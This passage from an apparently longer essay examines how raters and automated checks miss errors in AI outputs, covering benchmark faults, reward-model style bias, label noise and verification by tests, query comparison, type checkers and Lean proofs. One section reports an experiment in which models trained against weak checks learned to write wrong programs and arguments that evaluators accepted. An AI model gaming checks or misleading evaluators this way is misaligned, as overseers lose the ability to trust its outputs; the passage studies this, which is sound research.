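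Physics benchmarks have faults too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists and had AI agents attempt them. A program graded only the final numerical answer. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. An automated analysis after the final runs found two questions that left some conventions open, so the researchers accepted every convention the agents had chosen. These two questions were ambiguous, like the one about the doctor's diagnosis, but that doesn't mean the specialists' answers were wrong.

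*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-graded six other physics benchmarks and found faulty problems or solutions in all of them. These faults accounted for 63% of the error cases that the experts audited. In many cases the reference solution was wrong and the model's was right. The 63% is a share of the audited errors, not of all reference solutions. If a benchmark has 100 problems, five with faulty solutions, and a model makes three real mistakes on the rest, the faulty solutions account for five of the eight apparent errors, or about 63%. That share grows as models make fewer real mistakes.

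These specialists weren't choosing between two outputs, so the audits don't measure how often preference raters detect errors. They still give strong reason to doubt that hiring experts would solve the problem, since most preference raters have less expertise and much less time than these specialists.

### Charts

There is very little direct evidence on how often paid raters miss errors in charts. No published experiment seems to have put wrong values into generated charts and counted how many preference raters noticed. Some studies report how often raters of generated plots agree with one another, but raters can agree because they all missed the same wrong value. The closest thing to a detection rate probably comes from Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, where people compared printed numbers with a table and didn't have to read values off bars.

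In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualization to explore data about films or cars with ChatGPT. Across 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced 178 charts. The researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely usable. Fifty charts had a truncated axis, which can exaggerate differences.

After each task, participants wrote down three to five things they had learned from the data. Eleven of these statements, around 5%, were factually wrong. Ten came from charts in which the researchers had found flaws, and participants had not copied any of them from ChatGPT.

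Participants hardly ever checked the data behind a chart. The researchers counted three attempts in 60 sessions, mostly requests for ChatGPT to explain its calculations. Several participants were sceptical, and one said that ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong". Even so, participants on average rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. A paid rater told to look for errors would presumably check more often, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often raters catch errors.

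Checking would have mattered in at least one case. Two participants working separately got line charts of film budgets and earnings over time that had almost the same design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average per film on one and the yearly total for all films on the other. Lee and colleagues found that participants were often unaware that ChatGPT was making such choices for them. A rater who saw both charts would notice the contradiction but would have to check the calculation behind each line to know which chart answered the question.

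## What missed errors teach the model

A rater who misses an error still has to choose between the outputs, and her choice goes into the training data with all the others. The harm to the model depends on how often raters notice the error and which output they prefer when they don't.

### From detection rate to reward

Suppose a rater compares two outputs, one correct and one with a small factual error. She notices the error with probability d, the detection rate, and then picks the correct output. If she misses it, she goes by looks and picks the correct output with probability s. When the two look equally good, s is 0.5. When the wrong one looks better, s is lower. Altogether, she picks the correct output with probability

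p = d + (1 - d)s

The Bradley-Terry formula converts this probability into a difference in score:

r_correct - r_wrong = ln( p / (1 - p) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A reward model that fitted this pair perfectly would arrive at exactly this gap. Real reward models only approximate it, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, because one model has to fit many pairs at once. Here are three cases:

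| Case | d | s | p | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters usually notice, and the outputs look equally good | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Raters seldom notice, and the outputs look equally good | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Raters seldom notice, and the wrong output looks better | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 | -0.24 |

In the second case, raters miss four errors out of five, yet the correct output still gets a higher reward. Raters who miss the error split evenly between the two outputs, so the few who see it decide the result. In the third case, the wrong output gets a higher reward, which could happen if the loop that stops one item early had tidier comments than the correct one.

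The correct output loses its lead when p falls to 0.5, which happens at a detection rate of

d = (0.5 - s) / (1 - s)

For s = 0.3, this break-even rate is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. It rises as the wrong output gets more attractive but never exceeds 0.5, so an error that most raters notice always lowers the reward. In the emissions experiment, the participants who needed to know the reporting rules caught 31% of errors, which would be just above the break-even rate at s = 0.3.

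A majority vote among three raters helps only when p is above the break-even rate. It raises a p of 0.60 to 0.65 but lowers a p of 0.44 to 0.41. Below that rate, collecting more labels without a vote doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of 0.44 more precise.

Training can magnify a small gap, such as the -0.24 in the third case. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal language model's odds of producing the correct output rather than the wrong one are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the starting model writes the correct loop 90% of the time and the faulty one 10% of the time, the optimal model writes the correct loop only about 45% of the time with β = 0.1, and about 85% with β = 0.5. A training run that stops before the optimum would do less damage.

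The calculation assumes that raters judge independently, that each pair contains exactly one error, and that no rater mistakenly sees an error in the correct output. Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions. All three CodePrefBench developers overlooked the same requirement about lower-case letters, and voting doesn't help when every rater misses the same error. If both outputs contain an error, a rater who notices only one will choose the output whose error she missed, so her label rewards the error that was harder to see.

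Labels can also be mostly right and still teach the wrong thing. If raters who miss the error choose the correct output 70% of the time because it looks better (s = 0.7), and raters detect the error 20% of the time, then 76% of labels are correct (p = 0.76). Out of every 76 correct labels, 20 come from raters who saw the error and 56 from raters who preferred the correct output's appearance. A reward model could predict most of these labels from appearance alone, and this wouldn't be noticed until it scored an incorrect output that looked good.

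### When style and correctness conflict

Preference data contains many such cues. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier measurements in which the longer answer was preferred in 56 to 63% of pairs in open datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild tendency into a strong link between length and score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how several surface features affected reward models and people. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and -0.12 with people's, so people, if anything, slightly disliked them.

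Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models can identify the better of two answers regardless of style. Both answers in each pair were written by GPT-4o. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and used unit tests or stored solutions to find one right and one wrong. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert errors into its own correct answers, and people verified the results. A fourth group of pairs covered safety.

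GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to produce three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the "Normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the "Hard" ones. Guessing would score 50% in each group.

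One example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The right answer says it illustrates superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead. One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives each about a 50% chance of being preferred. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

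The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a reward model gave the right answer the higher score.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard preference data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, same data reweighted (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
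| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model in the table had the best overall average of the nearly 40 that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, but on the Hard comparisons it scored 30.7% for code and 28.4% for mathematics. Scores that far below 50% mean that it usually rated the more elaborate wrong answer higher, as in the third case above.

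It is less certain that a reward model's poor score leads to a poor language model. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained with them, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. With so few models, the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

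The two Gemma rows come from an attempt by Wang and colleagues to remove the style bias without collecting new labels. They estimated how each training pair affected the reward model's performance on the Easy and Hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Hard, fell by 14 on Easy, and barely changed on Normal. In the formula, s moved closer to 0.5 and d stayed the same. Formatting influenced the new model less, but the model was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the formatting matched. They also used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so its scores are an optimistic measure of the method.

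Much better data raised scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected by human checking and automated filtering. The best of them, which also learned from discarded pairs with the labels reversed, scored 93.5% on Hard. So a reward model with only 8 billion parameters can learn to resist style almost completely, at least on this test. The starting model also mattered, since training on the same 26 million pairs gave 86.5% with Llama 3.1 and 70.1% with a Qwen3 model of similar size.

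Even the strongest of these models missed errors in code, scoring 85.7% on the coding part of JudgeBench, another test of choosing the correct answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 83.3% when set to reason briefly and 100% when set to reason at length.

Most other reward models remain weak on code. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores for 16 reward models and language-model judges. Their accuracy on RM-Bench's code problems, averaged over all nine style pairings, ranged from 47.5% to 66.6%. The comparison left out Skywork-Reward-V2 and the leading language models of 2026, so its results apply to ordinary open reward models and some older judges.

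RightDiff is a reward model that lists the differences between two answers, labels each one as material or immaterial, and judges only by the material ones. Training rewards it only for a correct verdict, and the reward is larger the better its listed differences match a verified list. The larger version scored 73.1% on factual questions, the highest in the comparison, but only 63.2% on code. Listing differences makes it easier to ignore formatting but doesn't reveal what a program returns.

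### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Researchers call preference labels that disagree with the truth "label noise", and it seems to be common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers. Models trained on such data still improve because random mistakes, unlike mistakes that raters share, largely cancel out.

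Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels changes the correct output's share of the votes from p to (1 - ε)p + ε(1 - p). Flipping 30% of the labels reduces a share of 0.95 to 0.68. The correct output still gets most of the votes, but the gap between the two outputs' scores shrinks from 2.94 to 0.75. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same pattern in real reward models, whose accuracy held up under substantial random flipping while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

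Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects the trained language model. They used DPO to train a small model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They treated the preferences of a much larger reward model as correct and corrupted them by a chosen amount. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. At noise rates below 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise and made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

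Gao and colleagues tested three types of label noise. One flipped labels at random, and the other two made mistakes more likely when the answers were close in quality. At the same noise rate, all three did about equal harm, but none of them favoured the better-looking answer. The larger reward model had also been trained on human preferences, so if raters consistently missed some kind of error, the model would probably have missed it too, and the experiment would have counted the resulting labels as correct.

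A reward model can seem robust to noisy labels when it has learned nothing about correctness. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of a dataset's labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench. The overall score stayed at about 65% with a quarter of the labels replaced, then fell to 63% with half replaced and 45% with all of them replaced. On code, however, the score fell only from 51.5% with the original labels to 49.8% with entirely random ones, because the reward model was practically guessing to begin with.

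Standard corrections for noise can make shared mistakes worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for labels with a known flip rate ε. For a single pair, the correction amounts to replacing the observed share p with

(p - ε) / (1 - 2ε)

If 20% of labels really are flipped at random, the formula recovers the true share. But it moves every share further from one half. With ε = 0.2, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.67, and a share of 0.44 becomes 0.40. The method fails at ε = 0.5, where the formula divides by zero.

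Another approach is to find labels that a trained model disagrees with and flip them. *RLTHF* (2025) reports flipping 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. DPO worked better with the flipped labels than with the originals, so the flipping must have corrected more mistakes than it introduced. This works when most raters got a given kind of comparison right. In the third case most of them got it wrong, so a model trained on their labels would disagree with the raters who had noticed the error, and the procedure would flip their correct labels.

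New information about which labels are wrong seems more useful than statistical correction. In tests of the Skywork data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small initial set. In a smaller comparison, filtering new pairs with a language model raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Those averages cover many kinds of preference, so the 2.3-point gain may not come from catching errors in code or facts.

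### The dispute over misleading models

The derivation treats d as fixed, but d could fall during training if a language model is rewarded more for errors that raters miss and learns to make more of them. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, ICLR 2025), though later work has cast serious doubt on half of it.

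The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

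The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward was meant to imitate a hurried human judge, and its correlation with the real evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves.

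The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each QuALITY answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
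|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. The detection rate for programs fell from about 70% to 52%, even though the students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they contained fewer of the obvious slips that the students looked for first. One wrong program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

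Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in the code while trying to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the QuALITY training cut every story off after fewer than 500 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable with certainty. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but never the story, so they couldn't tell a true argument from one that was only plausible.

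Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy slipped, but the trained model had settled on giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

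The missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. With the shortened stories put back and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. So the original result must have depended partly on the older model or on the lack of reasoning.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic because human judges often can't consult a whole document either. That defence has some merit. A reward model without the story is a case where d is close to zero, and the formula predicts that training will then reward appearance. But most developers would try not to train a model on questions it has no way of answering. The rerun's reward model, by contrast, had the whole story and a marker showing which quotations were genuine, so it could check much more than a person with three minutes. Neither experiment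 tested a reward model based on raters who catch some errors and miss others.

The QuALITY experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its measurements may well be accurate, but the models came from a badly broken training run. They also did not test the task-specific reward model, although it lacked the same information. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They question how strong the effect is when paid raters give the feedback.

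The programming result is sounder, but it has been checked less. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training on APPS. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the students found the code hard to follow. The limit is a less obvious explanation for wrong programs that pass a student's simple tests, because the training rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

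A comparison in the original paper also suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained the coding model to pass all the tests for each problem, it wrote correct programs more often, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose much less. If those runs had the same length limits, the limits can't explain the difference. Because the original reward was based on only a pair of easy tests, the experiment is better evidence about training against checks that miss errors than about preference labels themselves. Settling the question would take a rerun with complete problem descriptions, a reward model trained on real raters' choices, and a new group of evaluators.

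## Checking code, queries and proofs by machine

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the coding model wrote more correct programs when the reward required passing every test than when it required passing only the two easiest. Passing every test is much stronger evidence that a program is correct, and other automatic checks also differ in how much a pass establishes. A successful run shows only that a program didn't crash on one input, while an accepted formal proof shows that a statement follows from a short list of axioms.

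### Compiling and running

The easiest check is to try to run the program. In many languages, a compiler first translates the code into machine instructions and stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. Python checks less in advance. It rejects a missing bracket before the program runs, but a misspelled variable name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. If the code passes these early checks, the program runs on some input and either finishes or crashes.

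This check catches a rather arbitrary selection of errors. The loop that stops one item early because of a stray "- 1" passes, since it finishes normally and returns 7 on the list 3, 4, 5. If the stray term were "+ 1", an equally large error, the loop would try to read a fourth price that doesn't exist and crash. The chart with the bar at 48 and the café search with swapped coordinates also pass.

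Arbitrary code is also hard to run. Liu and colleagues, whose CodePrefBench relies on running programs, point out that a program may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software, and that these requirements are hard to work out from the code. Some code is a fragment that can't run without the rest of its program. If a correct program crashes because the testing machine lacks a library, the result is a false fail, meaning the check rejects a correct artifact.

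### Unit tests

A unit test is an input together with the result that the program should return for it. To test the faulty loop, we can put it in a function:

```
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        total = total + prices[i]
    return total
```

Here are three tests:

| Input | Expected result | Actual result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 0 | 0 | Pass |
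| 6, 1, 0 | 7 | 7 | Pass |
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | Fail |

With an empty list, the loop adds nothing and the total stays at 0, which is correct. In the second test, the loop skips the last price, but that price is zero, so the total is still correct. Programmers learn to test empty lists and zeros because they often cause errors, but here only the third list ends in a price that changes the total.

If the expected result is right, a failed test proves that the program has an error. A pass covers only the inputs in the test suite. When an error affects a fraction f of all possible inputs, the probability that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

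(1 - f)^n

The faulty loop is wrong for every list that doesn't end in zero, so almost any random list of prices would expose it. If an error affects only 1% of inputs, 34 random tests, the average number per problem in APPS, would miss it about 71% of the time, and 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. People who write tests can do better than random choice by choosing inputs likely to cause errors, such as the zero that broke one of the CodePrefBench programs.

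Someone also has to supply the expected results. Usually a developer runs a trusted solution on each input and stores the output. Without a trusted solution, developers can sometimes test a property that any correct program must have. For example, the total of 3 and 4, plus the total of 5, should equal the total of 3, 4 and 5. The faulty function fails this test because it returns 3 and 0 for the parts and 7 for the whole. Developers can use this test without working out that the correct total is 12, but a function that always returns 0 would also pass it.

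Running two correct programs can also show which is faster. For the efficiency pairs in CodePrefBench, Liu and colleagues counted the instructions the processor executed. That count varies less between runs than elapsed time, which depends on what else the machine is doing.

### Comparing query results

A database query is usually too short to test in parts. The standard check runs the generated query and a reference query on the same database and compares the rows they return. The generated query passes if the results match, even if it is written differently from the reference.

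Suppose the generated query has the coordinates of the Paris search the wrong way round. In the database system Snowflake, a point takes its longitude first, so the relevant parts of the reference query and the generated query are:

```
ST_DWITHIN(location, ST_POINT(2.35, 48.86), 1000)
ST_DWITHIN(location, ST_POINT(48.86, 2.35), 1000)
```

The reference query and the generated query both look for places within 1,000 metres of a point, but the generated query swaps the point's coordinates. If the database lists 40 cafés in central Paris, the reference query returns 40 rows and the generated query returns none. The check fails the generated query because the results differ, so it needs no geographic rules. But if the database covers only Lyon, both queries return nothing, and the check passes the generated query despite the swapped coordinates. This is a false pass, in which the check accepts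 a wrong artifact.

Two queries can also agree by accident when they do return something. Consider the question "How many customers have placed an order?" and these two attempts to answer it:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders;
SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders;
```

The first query counts customers and the second counts orders. In a database with one order each from Ana, Ben and Chloé, both return 3. Once Ana orders again, the first still returns 3 but the second returns 4. Jin, Zhu and colleagues found queries with a date range that ends at the start of its last day. These are similarly hard to catch because they return the right rows whenever the database has no matching entries on that day.

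Running both queries on several databases, or on one with more rows, makes accidental agreement less likely. Jin, Zhu and colleagues noticed that the databases supplied with BIRD Mini-Dev had fewer rows than those of the larger set it came from, so they used the larger set's databases for their audit. More data can't rule out accidental agreement entirely, because no procedure can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether they would return the same rows on every database.

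The comparison can also be too strict. A correct query may list the same customers in a different order, or include a column with their names when the reference query has only their numbers. Whoever sets up the check has to decide which differences matter, and some questions don't make this clear. If the reference query is wrong, as many were in the two audited benchmarks, the comparison can reject a correct query and accept one that repeats the mistake.

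The AI agent in the same audit could test each aspect of an example with small queries of its own, for up to 30 rounds, so it didn't have to trust the reference query. Of the examples it flagged, 83% in BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% in Spider 2.0-Snow were faulty. It also flagged 138 of the 161 faulty examples that the experts at Arcwise had reported. But the agent only wrote reports, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. Without them, about one in six of the examples it flagged in BIRD Mini-Dev would have been wrongly counted as faulty.

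### Type checkers and static analysers

Tests and query comparisons depend on the inputs or data someone chose. Some other checks analyze the code without running it, so their results can apply to every input.

A type checker works out what kind of value each part of a program handles, such as a number, a piece of text or a list, and rejects operations that don't work on that kind of value. In a language with strict rules, a program that passes the check will never try to divide a word by a number, whatever the input. Python's type checkers give a weaker assurance because programmers can leave parts of the code without type labels.

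The loop that stops one item early passes, since it takes a list of numbers and returns a number. So do the swapped coordinates, because latitude and longitude are both numbers. A programmer can change that by declaring them as different types:

```
Latitude = NewType("Latitude", float)
Longitude = NewType("Longitude", float)

def cafes_near(lat: Latitude, lon: Longitude): ...
```

The type checker now rejects any call that passes a longitude first. It doesn't detect a number that was given the wrong label, so it would still accept 2.35, the longitude of Paris, if someone had labelled it a latitude.

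Static analysers check for a wider range of faults. Some search for known dangerous patterns, such as a program that inserts a visitor's text directly into a command. Others calculate which values a variable could take. This second kind can detect that the loop with the stray "+ 1" will read past the end of the list. It would not flag the loop with the stray "- 1", because every position that loop visits exists. Skipping the last price is an error only if the program is meant to add up all the prices, and the code doesn't specify that.

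Analysers also warn about faults that can't occur. Here is a harmless piece of code:

```
if len(prices) > 0:
    cheapest = min(prices)
if len(prices) > 0:
    print(cheapest)
```

A simple analyser may warn that `cheapest` might not have a value when the last line runs. It allows for the first condition being false and the second true, which is impossible because the two conditions are the same. A cleverer analyser would handle this example, but the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour correctly for every program. An analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to reach a verdict.

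This affects how we should read the developers' poor score on security in CodePrefBench. Liu and colleagues began with 351 Python examples in which security analysers had found a vulnerability. They had GPT-4o repair each one, ran the analysers again to confirm the repair, and ended up with 207 pairs. A "secure" program in this benchmark is therefore one that no longer triggers a warning. If some of the original warnings were false alarms, the developers may have been right to see no clear winner in those pairs. False alarms probably don't account for a tie rate of nearly three in four, but they could account for part of the gap between the developers and the benchmark.

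### Circuits and solid parts

Engineers also write code that specifies circuits, using a hardware description language such as Verilog. A simulator calculates the circuit's signals at each tick of its clock. The engineer supplies a testbench, the hardware version of a unit test, which feeds signals in and compares the output with what it should be.

Simulation has the same weakness as unit tests. The following circuit should count from 0 to 9 and then start again:

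```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (count == 10) count <= 0;
  else count <= count + 1;
```

The 10 in the code should be a 9. Starting from 0, the circuit works correctly for nine ticks, but on the tenth it shows 10 instead of 0. A testbench that stops after eight ticks misses the error.

A simulator can test a small circuit on every possible input. An adder for two 8-bit numbers, for example, has 65,536 input pairs. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second, so chip designers also use programs that prove mathematically that two circuits are equivalent. A logic simulation can also leave out physical effects such as wiring delays, in which case passing doesn't show that the finished chip will be fast enough.

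Computer-aided design (CAD) models can also be written as code, with a script that builds a part from boxes, cylinders and holes. A geometry engine runs the script to construct the solid. A check can then measure the solid's volume and dimensions and the distances between its features. It can also confirm that the surface is closed, since a part with a gap has no definite inside.

Whether a check catches an error depends on what it measures. Suppose a plate measures 100 by 60 millimetres and has four bolt holes 6 millimetres across, one of them 2 millimetres out of place. Its volume is exactly right. A common measure of overall similarity is intersection over union, the volume that two solids share divided by the volume that they cover together. This measure is 99.6% for the plate and the correct version, so a check that accepts anything above 99% would pass the plate even though the fourth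 bolt won't fit. The check would catch the error if it compared the positions of the holes, or placed model bolts where they belong and looked for overlap with the plate.

### Proof checkers

A program that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one. A mathematical proof covers every case, but people make mistakes in proofs, such as a wrong plus or minus sign, and reviewers overlook them. Proof assistants address this by checking each step by machine. The most widely adopted is Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

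To use Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes both the statement and its proof as code. Here is a line of school algebra:

```
theorem sub_squared (a b : ℤ) :
    (a - b)^2 = a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 := by ring
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones. The statement comes before `:=` and is followed by a call to `ring`, a procedure that looks for a proof using the ordinary rules of algebra. Changing the first minus sign on the right-hand side to a plus makes the statement false. If a and b are both 1, for example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. `ring` then finds no proof, and Lean reports an error.

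Procedures such as `ring` can be long and complicated and may contain bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them being correct. Each one has to produce a complete proof made of very small steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of rules. One rule allows a proof of B from a proof of A and a proof that A implies B. The two As have to match exactly, so if an earlier result gives -x and the next step needs x, the kernel rejects the proof. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks.

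Everything then depends on the kernel. Lean's developers (2026) list several independent versions of it in different programming languages, so that a disagreement between them can expose a bug. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one such bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted. The September notes report three more flaws, which developers found by having AI attack the kernel. An accidental error in a proof is unlikely to exploit such a flaw.

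Lean can also verify ordinary software. Lean's creator, de Moura, describes in *Lean* (2026) how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a file-compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

"Correct" here means that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For compression, an obvious requirement is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets that requirement. To rule that program out, the specification would also have to restrict the format or size of the compressed file. A specification for the price function could require that the result equal the sum of all the prices, and then no valid proof could show that the loop with the stray "- 1" meets it. If the specification contained the same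 "- 1", the faulty loop would pass.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example from number theory. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, which includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

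In this case the slip does no lasting harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone assumed by mistake that n was both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and the statement would be true for that reason alone. The kernel would accept a very short, correct proof of it.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot the mistake about zero in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on a long series of definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that formal statement depends on about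 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a reasonable argument, since most random slips in a definition would probably make such an intricate theorem false, and so impossible to prove. The argument is weaker for slips that make a theorem easier to prove, and for simpler theorems, which are more likely to remain true after a slip.

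### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which proved or made progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected results, quotes a warning from the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

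Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after their release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena notes. An attempt to formalize the first one completely would have failed at the wrong sign, because that step breaks the rules. Attempts to formalize the dependent manuscripts would also have failed, unless their code assumed the first result without proof, and Lean can list such assumptions for any theorem. The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that formal checking works, because about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and a single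 random error would more likely than not have fallen among them. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs.

A manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't formally prove its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Xena considers an impressive result. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who reads only that a manuscript "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

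For the rest, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the one in the manuscript. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42% in *On mass-produced math*, but added that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to Xena, nobody had checked this systematically, although the author had no reason to expect errors in the statements. Comparing statements is a much smaller job than reviewing whole proofs, and a Lean expert can usually check a short one quickly.

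The proof also has to compile, which can take powerful hardware. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author ran the code in isolation, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. Most formal proofs are far smaller.

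### Guarantees, requirements and costs

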